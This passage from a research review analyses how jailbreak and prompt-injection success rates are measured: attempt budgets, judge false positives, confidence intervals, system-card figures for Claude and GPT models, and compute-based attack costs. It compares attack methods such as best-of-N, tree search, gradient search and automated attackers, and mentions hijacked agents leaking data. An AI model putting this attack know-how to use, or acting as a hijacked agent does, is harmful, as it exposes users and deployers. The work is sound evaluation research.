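Nguyen and colleagues also found that changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna-7B, another small open model, an attack that rewrites the request had an ASR of 64% with up to 25 answers per goal, while a fictional-scenario template had 32% with one answer. When each attack could use at most five answers, the template reached 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The change in attempts may not explain the whole reversal, because the researchers also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one.

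### A shared budget of target calls

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents an evaluation protocol that gives attacks equal access to the target model. It measures access in target calls, where one call is one answer that the target model generates independently. An attack that requests ten answers in one batch uses ten calls. Refusals, answers that a filter blocks, and answers from an attack's warm-up also count.

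For each harmful request, the attack runs until the judge marks a response as a success or the attack has made B calls to the target model. ASR@B is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within B calls, and He and colleagues report it for every B from 1 to 100. They measure the budget in target calls because every black-box attack needs them, operators limit them, and anyone can count them, whereas the compute behind a commercial model is usually secret. Some researchers still prefer to measure compute, and a later section covers their approach.

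He et al. tested 11 attacks on five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. Three attacks use fixed templates, one is best-of-N, and seven use a language model to write prompts. On 200 requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a tree search over prompts succeeded more often than best-of-N at five calls (60.5% vs. 43.5%) but less often at 100 calls (91.5% vs. 96.0%).

The same pattern appears in the average over all five models on a different set of 100 requests. These are five of the eight attacks that He and colleagues ranked this way:

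| Type of attack | 1 call | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting inside set scenarios | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Tree search | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Search for a varied set of prompts | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| Step-by-step refinement | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

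Step-by-step refinement ranked last of the eight attacks at one call, third at five calls and sixth at 100. A paper promoting almost any of the lower four attacks could find a budget that made that attack look good.

Rewriting led at every budget, so the choice of budget doesn't affect its rank on these models. In a separate test on newer models, with 20 calls and a different judge, tree search beat rewriting on GPT-5 (50% to 31%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (43% to 21%) but lost on Gemini 3.1 Pro (12% to 54%).

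The number of target calls doesn't measure everything an attack requires. To break 60% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B, rewriting needed one target call per request and about 17 calls to the attacker's own model, while step-by-step refinement needed 13 target calls but only about seven attacker calls. He et al. therefore log attacker calls separately, and they acknowledge that neither count covers text length, price, or the work of writing templates by hand. The protocol also leaves out attacks that unfold over a conversation.

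All the target models ran at temperature 0, where repeating an unmodified request produces nearly the same answer each time. The protocol therefore has no plain-repetition baseline and uses best-of-N instead. Many deployed models sample their answers, which gives every attack extra chances to succeed that these curves don't include.

### False successes accumulate too

A shared budget makes the number of attempts equal, but it doesn't correct the judge. Suppose the judge wrongly counts a failed attempt as a success with probability f, and a model never complies with anything. If the errors are independent, the share of goals with at least one apparent success after K attempts is

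apparent ASR@K = 1 − (1 − f)^K

This is the formula for genuine successes with f in place of p, so a reader can't tell from the curve alone whether the model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time or the judge makes a mistake 1% of the time.

| False-positive rate per answer | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
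| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 100% |
| 3.9% | 3.9% | 32.8% | 98.1% | 100% |

The last row uses a measured rate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of answers. The best judge, which breaks each request into sub-questions and scores them separately, had a false-positive rate of 5.8% on one set and 3.9% on the other. The other five judges did worse.

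Real curves should be less distorted than that row suggests. The 3.9% comes from a set without refusals, in which Mu's judges had to classify ambiguous answers. A model that never complies will mostly refuse outright, and judges rarely misread a plain refusal. Errors also cluster, because a judge may repeatedly misread one kind of answer on one goal and never make that mistake on others. Clustering flattens the curve, as it does for genuine successes, so the formula gives the highest apparent ASR possible at an average error rate of f.

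Missed successes distort the measured ASR much less at large K, although false positives distort it more. If an attack works 5% of the time and the judge misses half of its successes, the measured ASR after one attempt is 2.5% instead of 5%. After 100 attempts it is 92% instead of 99%, because a single detected success is enough for the attack to count as successful.

False positives distort estimates most for the hardest goals, which determine the far end of the curve. If a goal has a true success chance of 0.1% per attempt and the judge wrongly flags 1% of failures, about ten in eleven flagged answers are false positives. A goal that a filter always blocks will appear to have a success chance of f, the judge's false positive rate, so any forecast fitted to the judge's counts will predict that the attacker eventually succeeds.

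*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, covering five attacks on four open models. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest attack success rate (ASR) according to the judge. Multiplying each ASR by the judge's precision (the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful) moved best-of-N from highest to lowest.

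The paper's headline finding, that judges do little better than a coin flip, comes from testing four other judges only on the flagged answers, which left out the easy refusals. One of these judges, the HarmBench classifier, was right on 45% to 58% of two models' answers to plain requests, whereas in Mu's test it agreed with people on 88% of a broader mixture of answers. The filtering probably explains much of that difference. But when an evaluator counts any success in 100 attempts, the result depends on the judge's accuracy on the flagged answers.

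### Error rates that differ between models

Judge errors would be easier to tolerate if they affected every model equally. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that each truly give in to half of the attacks, with a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured ASRs are 0.46 and 0.60. For a single attempt, the expected figure is

measured ASR = s × a + f × (1 − a)

where a is the true success rate, s is the share of real successes that the judge catches and f is its false-positive rate. In the example, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on one model. On the other it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The overall accuracy is the same, but the second model looks much less safe.

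Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears more robust. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) in which an attack succeeded on 24% of goals for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but on 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge.

Error rates also differ between attacks. In the benchmark of Nguyen and colleagues, attacks that translate the request into a rarely used language had an average ASR of 96.0% when scored by the check for refusal phrases and 2.7% when scored by the judge model. They read the 50 answers that a scoring model had selected for Vicuna, and 31 of these only translated the request back into English.

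If an evaluator knows s and f, the formula can be turned round. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating both from a sample of answers that people have labelled and then calculating

corrected ASR = (measured ASR − f) ÷ (s − f)

If the measured ASR is 22%, s = 90% and f = 5%, the corrected ASR is 20%. The confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both the human-labelled sample and the test itself.

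The correction works well for single attempts but gets worse as the number of attempts grows. For ASR@100, s and f have to describe verdicts on whole goals, and a false positive rate of 1% per answer becomes 63% per goal. Even if the judge catches every real success, s − f falls from 0.99 to 0.37. The width of the interval is proportional to 1/(s − f), so it nearly triples. At 1,000 attempts, s − f is almost zero and the correction is useless.

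Evaluators also can't safely measure s and f on one model and reuse them for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with exam questions rather than jailbreaks. On biology questions, s − f for one judge was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. Sharing estimates between models can lead evaluators to conclude confidently that the worse model is better, as happened in Fiedler's data. Sharing would save labelling work, but evaluators need labels for each model to check whether sharing is safe.

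At large K, having people read the flagged answers is more practical than correcting the total. Showing that f is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 human-labelled failures with no judge errors, while reading a few flagged answers for each of 200 goals takes perhaps a day or two. *A Coin Flip for Safety* similarly recommends collecting several flagged answers per goal instead of stopping at the first. On average, this makes it more likely that at least one is real, but if the model never fulfils a goal, every flagged answer for it may be false. Using several judges helps less, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found goals on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

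### Keeping every attempt

These checks are possible only if the evaluator has saved the answers. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping every prompt and answer in order, including failed calls and retries, together with the judge's version, instructions, scores and threshold. They also recommend recording why each search stopped and using a separate judge for the final verdict, since a search can raise the score from the judge that guides it without producing anything useful.

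Stopping at the first apparent success saves calls but leaves the log incomplete. If a person later finds that the flagged answer was harmless, the evaluator can't tell whether a later attempt would have worked. They also can't count the goal as unbroken, because the attack never used the rest of its budget. Fair-ASR stops this way, so rescoring its saved answers with a stricter judge could not recover the correct curve.

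With a complete log, the evaluator can also calculate ASR at any smaller K, as long as the attempts are independent. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, treats an adaptive attack that learns from earlier answers as one trial with its own budget. The steps of such an attack depend on earlier ones, so the evaluator has to calculate its curve from the attempts in their original order.

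### Confidence intervals over goals

A test with 200 goals and 100 attempts per goal produces 20,000 answers, but ASR@100 rests on 200 outcomes, one per goal. An interval calculated as if there were 20,000 independent results would be far too narrow. He and colleagues instead use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. They draw a new list of goals at random from the original list, with the same length, so some goals appear more than once and others not at all.
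2. They recalculate every attack's full curve on the new list.
3. They repeat this 2,000 times and, at each budget, take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Each round of resampling uses the same goals for every attack, so an evaluator can also calculate the difference between two attacks in each round and obtain an interval for that difference. Goals are the right unit to resample because attempts on the same goal tend to succeed or fail together.

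On Llama 3.1 8B, the tree search led by 17 points at five calls. With 200 goals, the 95% interval for that lead is roughly 7 to 27 points if the two attacks' outcomes are independent. At 100 calls, best-of-N led by 4.5 points, with an interval from just below zero to about 9, so the evidence for a reversal is borderline on this model alone. It is more convincing in the averages over five models, where best-of-N finished seven points ahead.

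He and colleagues likewise warn against reading much into small gaps at a single budget, though the curves kept their general shape under resampling for both models they checked. Each of their intervals applies to a single budget, so a 95% band made from them has less than a 95% chance of containing the whole curve.

A bootstrap can also be misleading at the extremes. If an attack fails on all 50 goals, every resampled list gives an ASR of zero and the interval has no width. *Cortex* points out that this doesn't mean there is no uncertainty. Zero successes on 50 goals is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, if the goals are a random sample of the ones that matter.

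Resampling goals from a finished test measures only the uncertainty from the choice of goals. He and colleagues note that it leaves out the variation from rerunning the attacks, sampling new answers or using another judge. Nguyen and colleagues likewise note that the 100 answers per request in their own test amount to one experiment. To measure the rest of the uncertainty, an evaluator has to repeat the entire attack, including its search for prompts, and report how much the curve changes.

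## Attempt counts in AI developers' safety reports

When AI developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card, which describes how they tested the model and what they found. Some cards now give the success rate of prompt injections at two or three attempt counts, and each rate is a point on the ASR@K curve. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published several such cards since November 2025.

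### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company that runs an online arena where thousands of people try to break AI models. Gray Swan built the benchmark from attacks that had worked on several of those models, then measured how often an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* showed the results in a bar chart, and Willison (2025) copied out the numbers in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The last two columns show the success rates we would expect from the single-attempt rate if every goal were equally easy and attempts were independent.

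| Model | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 10, if all goals were equal | 100, if all goals were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 38.2% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% | 53.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 58.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% | 74.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% | 73.7% | 100% |

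After ten attempts, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 is less than five points below the calculated rate. After 100 attempts it is 36 points below, because 37% of the attacks' goals remain unachieved, when under the calculation almost none would. The successes must be concentrated on some goals, while nearly every attack in the benchmark fails on others.

Anthropic advertised Opus 4.5 as harder to trick than any other frontier model, and the table supports that at all three attempt counts. But Willison pointed out that in the same results, one attempt in twenty still works and an attacker with ten tries succeeds a third of the time, so he recommends designing applications on the assumption that a motivated attacker will get through.

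The 63.0% probably covers all the attack types in Gray Swan's benchmark, which includes jailbreaks and direct injections, where the user is the attacker, as well as text planted in a web page or email. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a figure of 16.5% for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts with planted text alone. Gray Swan and Anthropic had corrected some grading errors by then, which may explain part of the gap. VentureBeat described the three numbers as results for coding, but the card reports a separate coding test. In that test, when Opus 4.5 reasoned at length before acting, attacks succeeded in 0.3% of single attempts and in 10.0% of scenarios within 200 attempts.

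### What three points can and cannot settle

Three measured points limit where the curve can lie between them. If each attempt at a given goal has a fixed chance of success, ASR@K grows more slowly as K increases, so the curve between two measured points lies above the straight line joining them. For Opus 4.5, that line gives 47% at 50 attempts. ASR@50 also can't exceed the 63% measured at 100 attempts, so it should be between 47% and 63%.

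Beyond the last point there is no such limit. Here are two invented sets of goals that both match the Opus 4.5 figures to within about 0.1 points:

- In the first set, each attempt has a 7.8% chance of success on 59% of the goals and a 2% chance on another 4.5%. The rest never break.
- In the second set, each attempt has a 7.9% chance on 59% of the goals and a 0.1% chance on all the others.

| Attempts | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
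|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 4.7% | 33.6% | 62.9% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Second set | 4.7% | 33.5% | 62.9% | 84.9% | 100% |

The published figures can't show whether the surviving goals are unbreakable or only slow to break.

The figure at 100 attempts would have been hard to predict from the figures at 1 and 10. A Beta distribution fitted to those two gives about 85%, which is 22 points above the measured value. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 attempts and extrapolated this way would have made Opus 4.5 look much weaker on this benchmark than it was.

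### A newer benchmark that stops at 15 attempts

By 2026, recent Claude models were at or near the best possible score on Gray Swan's benchmark, and Anthropic stopped reporting results on it. Its replacement covers only attacks that use planted text. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several AI developers. It has 28 scenarios in which an agent writes code, operates a computer or uses other tools, and 1,130 attacks that try to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data.

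In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports attack success rates of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%, about 15 times as high with one attempt and 10 times as high with 15. If all of Sol's scenarios were equally easy to attack, its single-attempt rate would have led to 38% after 15 attempts instead of 20.0%, so its weaknesses are also concentrated in some scenarios. The same calculation gives 3.0% for Opus 5, but the published 0.2% is rounded too coarsely to show whether the difference from 2.0% is real.

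The new benchmark is harder, and Anthropic values it partly because it separates models at low attempt counts, but its curve stops at fewer attempts. Based on the shape of that curve, Opus 5 could have scored between 2% and about 13% at 100 attempts, which is a wide range for a customer who expects persistent attackers.

Whether 15 attempts are enough depends on how the attacker works. Anthropic argues that repeated attempts make detection more likely, which is a reason to focus on the low end of the curve. But an attacker may not need repeated attempts on the same target. In Anthropic's example, an attacker sends one malicious email to a thousand inboxes, each read by an AI agent. The single-attempt rate matters most here, since a rate of 0.2% means two hijacked agents on average. Even 0.2% may be too low, because the published rate is an average over many attacks and such an attacker would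 send the best one available.

### Successful attempts and broken scenarios

Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker that improves its attacks through search and reinforcement learning. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic reported Shade's success rates after one attempt and after 200. Shade never succeeded in coding. In computer use, where the model operates a graphical desktop, it succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts and at least once in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards, which look for injected instructions and alert the model, reduced these figures to 9.7% and 57.1%.

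Every 200-attempt success rate in the computer-use test is a multiple of 1/14, and later cards list 14 scenarios, so 78.6% means 11 scenarios and 57.1% means eight. The safeguards almost halved the success rate of a single attempt but protected only three more scenarios from an attacker with 200 attempts. The coding test has only 40 scenarios, so its measured success rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

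The card for Opus 5 uses a different pair of numbers, the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. Together they show how much the successes cluster. In computer use, 15 of Shade's 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded against Opus 5, all in one scenario. If the successes had fallen at random across the 14 scenarios, about nine would have had at least one. A developer can investigate one weak scenario, but failures spread thinly over nine would be much harder to fix.

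The share of attempts that succeed doesn't show how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once in many attempts. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, the attacker had 100 attempts at each web environment, but Anthropic reported only the share of attempts that succeeded, which was 8.0%, or 1.4% with new safeguards. At the lower rate, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 100 attempts could be anywhere from 1.4% to 76%, depending on how the successes are spread across environments. Another Claude model judged the attacks and sometimes counted failures as successes, so the true rates may be a little lower.

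Three months later, Anthropic published both the per-attempt and per-scenario attack success rates for a larger browser test, with ten attempts at each of 389 scenarios. Against Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning and no safeguards, 6.4% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 18.8% of scenarios. If every attempt had independently had a 6.4% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in about 48% of scenarios.

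### The same model against a stronger attacker

In Gray Swan's benchmarks, an extra attempt means another attack from a fixed list. A model that resists every attack on the list may still fall to one devised after Gray Swan compiled it. Anthropic has warned since the Opus 4.5 card that fixed sets of attacks can give "a false sense of security".

Gray Swan's choice of attacks also affects comparisons. Its benchmark includes attacks that people wrote in its competitions against particular models, so those models tend to do worse on it. In July, Anthropic marked Gemini 3.1 Pro's result as not directly comparable for this reason. In September, Anthropic dropped the models that recent competitions had targeted, which let it report on a larger set of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

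On the larger set, the attack success rate for Opus 5 at 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. The new attacks and scenarios probably account for most of the rise. Anthropic had also changed the set-up so that a safety filter could pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This is an unlikely cause, judging from the newer Claude Fable 5.1, where attacks succeeded about equally often whichever model answered. Fable 5.1's rates were 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% at 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

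Shade should be a harder test because it develops its own attacks, but its results also depend on how good the current version is. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, Shade failed on every computer-use scenario in 200 attempts if the model reasoned at length. Anthropic then asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker, which broke 78.6% of the scenarios against the same model in the same number of attempts. An ASR@K curve from the first attacker would have been flat at zero, and extending it to more attempts would probably not have revealed the weakness.

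This happened again in coding. The September 2026 card has results from two versions of Shade on the same 40 scenarios, each with 200 attempts per scenario. These are the results for models that reasoned at length, without the safeguard that scans for injected instructions:

| Model | Earlier Shade: attempts | Earlier Shade: scenarios | Stronger Shade: attempts | Stronger Shade: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
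| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 31 of 40 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 |

Opus 5 drops from the second most robust of the four models to the least. The scanning safeguard cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.9% of attempts to 18.2%, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. The per-attempt rates alone therefore make the safeguard look more effective than it is against an attacker with 200 tries, for whom it only increased the number of tries needed.

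In the second test, the safety filter sent about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came from those answers, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 56.9% is therefore a result for the two models combined, though it is a fair measure of what users would encounter with the filter on.

The 90.9% is probably too high for an ordinary attacker. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, while real attackers don't usually know the details of the deployment they are attacking. Anthropic regards the result as a stress test under a very permissive threat model. However, Gray Swan trained the earlier Shade against older Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones, so it didn't learn from the new models' answers, as a real attacker with access to the model could. The 2.7% is hard to rely on, since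 a better-trained attacker raised it more than thirtyfold.

The claim that a model is "as robust as the previous model" is therefore weaker than it sounds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, says in its summary that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection evaluation in the card. In coding, matching Opus 5 could mean that 3% of attack attempts succeed or that 91% do, depending on the attacker.

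### One average or several points

For each version of GPT-5.6, OpenAI published one average success rate for planted instructions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Each rate is the share of attack attempts that succeeded. With 15 attempts per scenario, an average of 3.77% could correspond to an ASR anywhere from 3.8% to 44%.

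The order of the three models is also the reverse of that in Anthropic's card for Opus 5, where Sol was the most robust at 15 attempts (20.0%), followed by Terra (30.4%) and Luna (43.9%).

| Model | OpenAI's tests, average per attempt | Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The two companies used different attacks and scenarios, which may fully explain the discrepancy. Luna's failures may also be spread over many scenarios and Sol's over few, so Luna could have the lower average and still break more often under repeated attack. Readers could have checked this second explanation if OpenAI had reported how many scenarios had at least one successful attack.

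Anthropic has been more open about attempt counts than OpenAI was in these tests. VentureBeat adds that the Opus 4.8 card was unusual in giving separate results for each kind of environment, such as coding and browsing. For Fable 5.1 at 15 attempts, Anthropic reports 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0% in other tool use, differences that a single overall figure of 1.0% would hide.

Still, the multi-attempt figures for GPT-5.6 and Gemini come from a competitor's safety report. Gray Swan ran the benchmark, which gives some protection against bias, but Anthropic chose which results to publish. In July Gray Swan tested the Claude models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had safeguards. Any such safeguards would tend to favour the other developers' models, so this difference doesn't explain Claude's lead. It matters more for a buyer comparing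 products, because an attacker also has to get past the safeguards each company adds.

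## Attack success as a function of compute

On an ASR@K curve, every attempt counts the same, but attempts differ greatly in how much computation they take. Putting a request into a ready-made template only requires the target model to write one answer, while one step of a gradient search takes more than a hundred passes through the model before it produces an answer. Since 2024, several research groups have replaced the attempt count with compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual arithmetic steps.

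### The work factor

Security engineers have long judged a protection by the effort it takes to defeat it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls this effort the work factor and advises designers to compare it with a potential attacker's resources. Cryptographers measure it in operations. NIST, the US standards agency, rates systems by bits of *security strength*. A system with S bits takes about 2^S operations to break, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. NIST no longer considers 80 bits secure enough.

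In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to language models. They argue that developers should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, rather than aim for perfect robustness.

The analogy is loose because a cipher's strength depends on the known attack that needs the least compute, whereas the compute figure for a language model usually describes one attack with one set of settings. Another attack may need less.

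### Counting the arithmetic

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ehghaghi and colleagues use a standard approximation for one forward pass, in which the model processes a text:

FLOPs ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the ratio is almost always close to 2:1 for deep networks in ordinary training conditions, but can range from 1:1 to 3:1.

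The cost of one attack step is then a sum of passes through up to three models:

- **Template attack:** the target model writes an answer, and the judge reads it.
- **Refinement attack:** the same, plus the attacker's own model, which rewrites the request after each failure.
- **Gradient search:** the same as the template attack, plus the equivalent of 131 forward passes over the prompt. Testing 128 candidate changes takes 128 of them, and Ehghaghi and colleagues charge three for the gradient.

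If the target and the judge each have 8 billion parameters, compute is proportional to the number of tokens. The average lengths in the paper are close to 100 tokens for the prompt, 250 for the answer and 2,000 for the judge's input. At these lengths, a template step processes 2,250 tokens and a gradient step processes 131 × 100 + 2,250 = 15,350, about seven times as many.

The gap would be far larger without the judge, which accounts for almost nine-tenths of the template step's compute. If the attacker reads the answers instead of using a judge, the template step shrinks to 250 tokens and the gradient step takes about 53 times as much compute. The judge's share depends on which judge the evaluator picked and gives no information about the target model. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) counts only the compute for finding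 prompts and generating answers toward the attacker's budget, so its totals aren't comparable with those of Ehghaghi and colleagues, even though both are in FLOPs.

The totals that Ehghaghi and colleagues publish are also only about a quarter of what their formulas give for these lengths. The ratios between attacks are safer to rely on because they agree with the formulas.

### The risk-compute curve

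Ehghaghi and colleagues limit the number of steps per request and measure risk and compute at each limit. Risk is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within the limit, and compute is the average number of FLOPs spent per request up to that limit. Each limit gives one point on the curve, with compute on the horizontal axis and risk on the vertical axis.

An attack stops as soon as the judge records a success, so requests that break early add little to the average compute. The values on the horizontal axis therefore depend partly on the attack's results. Suppose every step uses one unit of compute, and an evaluator attacks two models with ten requests each and a limit of four steps. Against model P, the attack succeeds on six requests at the first step and never succeeds on the other four. Against model Q, it succeeds on one more request at each step.

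| Model | Requests broken | Average spending |
|---|---|---|
| P | 6 of 10 | (6 × 1 + 4 × 4) ÷ 10 = 2.2 units |
| Q | 4 of 10 | (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 × 4) ÷ 10 = 3.4 units |

The attacker was willing to use up to four units of compute per request on both models, but the two results appear at different places on the axis because it shows the average compute used. That average is the right measure for someone who wants to break many requests and needs to estimate the total compute, as long as they can recognise a success and stop. It doesn't show what an attacker with a fixed compute budget can do to each model. To show that, the evaluator can plot the same results against the step limit multiplied by the compute per step.

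Compute to 50% risk is the average compute at the first tested limit where risk reaches 50%. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested limits of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps, so an attack that reaches 50% risk at five steps is recorded at six. If an attack never reaches 50%, they set the figure to infinity, which means only that ten steps were not enough. The gradient search in the comparison by Huang and colleagues ran for 500 steps.

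### Results by training stage

Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked ten open models with the three attacks above, using 200 harmful requests from one benchmark and 100 from another. They repeated every run with ten random seeds.

Four of the models are successive training stages of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3. The base model is trained only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate example answers, and preference training teaches it to favour the better of two answers. The final stage rewards correct answers on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems. The table gives the compute to 50% risk on the larger benchmark, in trillions of FLOPs (TFLOPs), with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

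| Tulu 3 stage | Gradient search | Refinement | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | never (31%) | never (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Preference training | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Checkable rewards | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |

The model was hardest to break after supervised fine-tuning, and later training removed part of that protection. Developers normally release the model from the last training stage, and the template attack needed only half as much compute to break it as to break the supervised fine-tuned model. The second benchmark showed the same pattern, but it shares some requests with the first, so it isn't fully independent evidence.

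Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that preference training overfits to data with few adversarial examples, and that rewards for checkable answers displace careful refusals. They did not test either explanation. The Tulu 3 developers had also reported that safety got worse after these training stages.

The 50% threshold exaggerates some of these differences. The attack success rate for templates on the fine-tuned model was 50% ± 2 points, so a slightly lower result would have changed 52.4 to "never". The gap between 521.2 and 503.6 is within the margin of error.

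For the training stages, a curve over compute adds little to a curve over attempts. All four models are the same size, so a step of a given attack takes about the same compute on each, and changing the unit mostly rescales the axis. The fine-tuned model ranks first under all three attacks by ten-step success rate too.

Compute matters more for comparing the attacks. Against the final model, gradient search took about 20 times as much compute as templates to reach 50% risk. In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) modelled success scores as a function of FLOPs for four kinds of attack, using curves that rise and then level off. They likewise found that attacks which rewrite prompts in ordinary language tend to need less compute than attacks based on optimisation.

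### Safety training that helped against some attacks

Alibaba's Qwen3-4B model has a variant, SafeRL, with further training to resist harmful requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the two on the same benchmark, again measuring compute in TFLOPs.

| Model | Gradient search | Refinement | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | never (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

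Under the refinement attack, the two curves cross, with SafeRL easier to break than the other model at low compute and harder to break at higher compute. SafeRL needs more compute to reach 50% risk, but that number doesn't show the crossing, so a reader worried about casual attackers would pick the wrong model if they relied on it.

Under gradient search, SafeRL was less robust than the original model at every level of compute, and the attack's success rate after ten steps was almost twice as high against SafeRL. The second benchmark showed the same pattern, with success rates of 63% against SafeRL and 28% against the original. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because SafeRL was trained on adversarial prompts in natural language, while gradient search produces strings of tokens unlike anything in that training. That is plausible, and SafeRL would then resemble image classifiers that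 resist only perturbations measured in the norm they were trained against.

The template result is the least clear. The paper's text describes SafeRL's curve as below the original's throughout, but a figure caption describes the two as nearly identical. The ten-step success rates differ by three points, which is within the margin of error, but the attack needed about 16% more compute to reach 50% risk on SafeRL. On the second benchmark, the attack took about a fifth more compute on SafeRL and ended with a success rate one point higher than on the original. The extra training seems to have slowed this attack slightly without stopping it.

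A total for the whole benchmark also hides differences between kinds of request. For SafeRL under templates, harassment requests took about five times as much compute to reach 50% risk as cybercrime requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that safety training data covers some kinds of harm much more thoroughly than others.

The refinement column deserves some caution because the judge read the attacker's rewritten request rather than the original, so it could not tell whether the answer still served the original goal. One of the paper's examples starts with a request about pirating files without getting caught and ends with a guide to sharing open-source software, which was recorded as a success. Mistakes like this make the refinement attack appear to need less compute than it does, and they may affect some models more than others.

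### Whether a higher cost protects a model

Using compute as a measure of safety assumes that attacks that need a lot of compute deter people. On these models, even the most compute-intensive attack, gradient search, took only 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and attacking a much bigger one would take more compute, but a few minutes would usually not deter someone who can run a model at home.

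The gains are small when measured in bits, the unit cryptographers use. Fine-tuning raised the compute needed for the template attack from 9.2 to 52.4 TFLOPs, a factor of 5.7 or about 2.5 bits. Preference training and training with checkable rewards then together reduced that gain by one bit.

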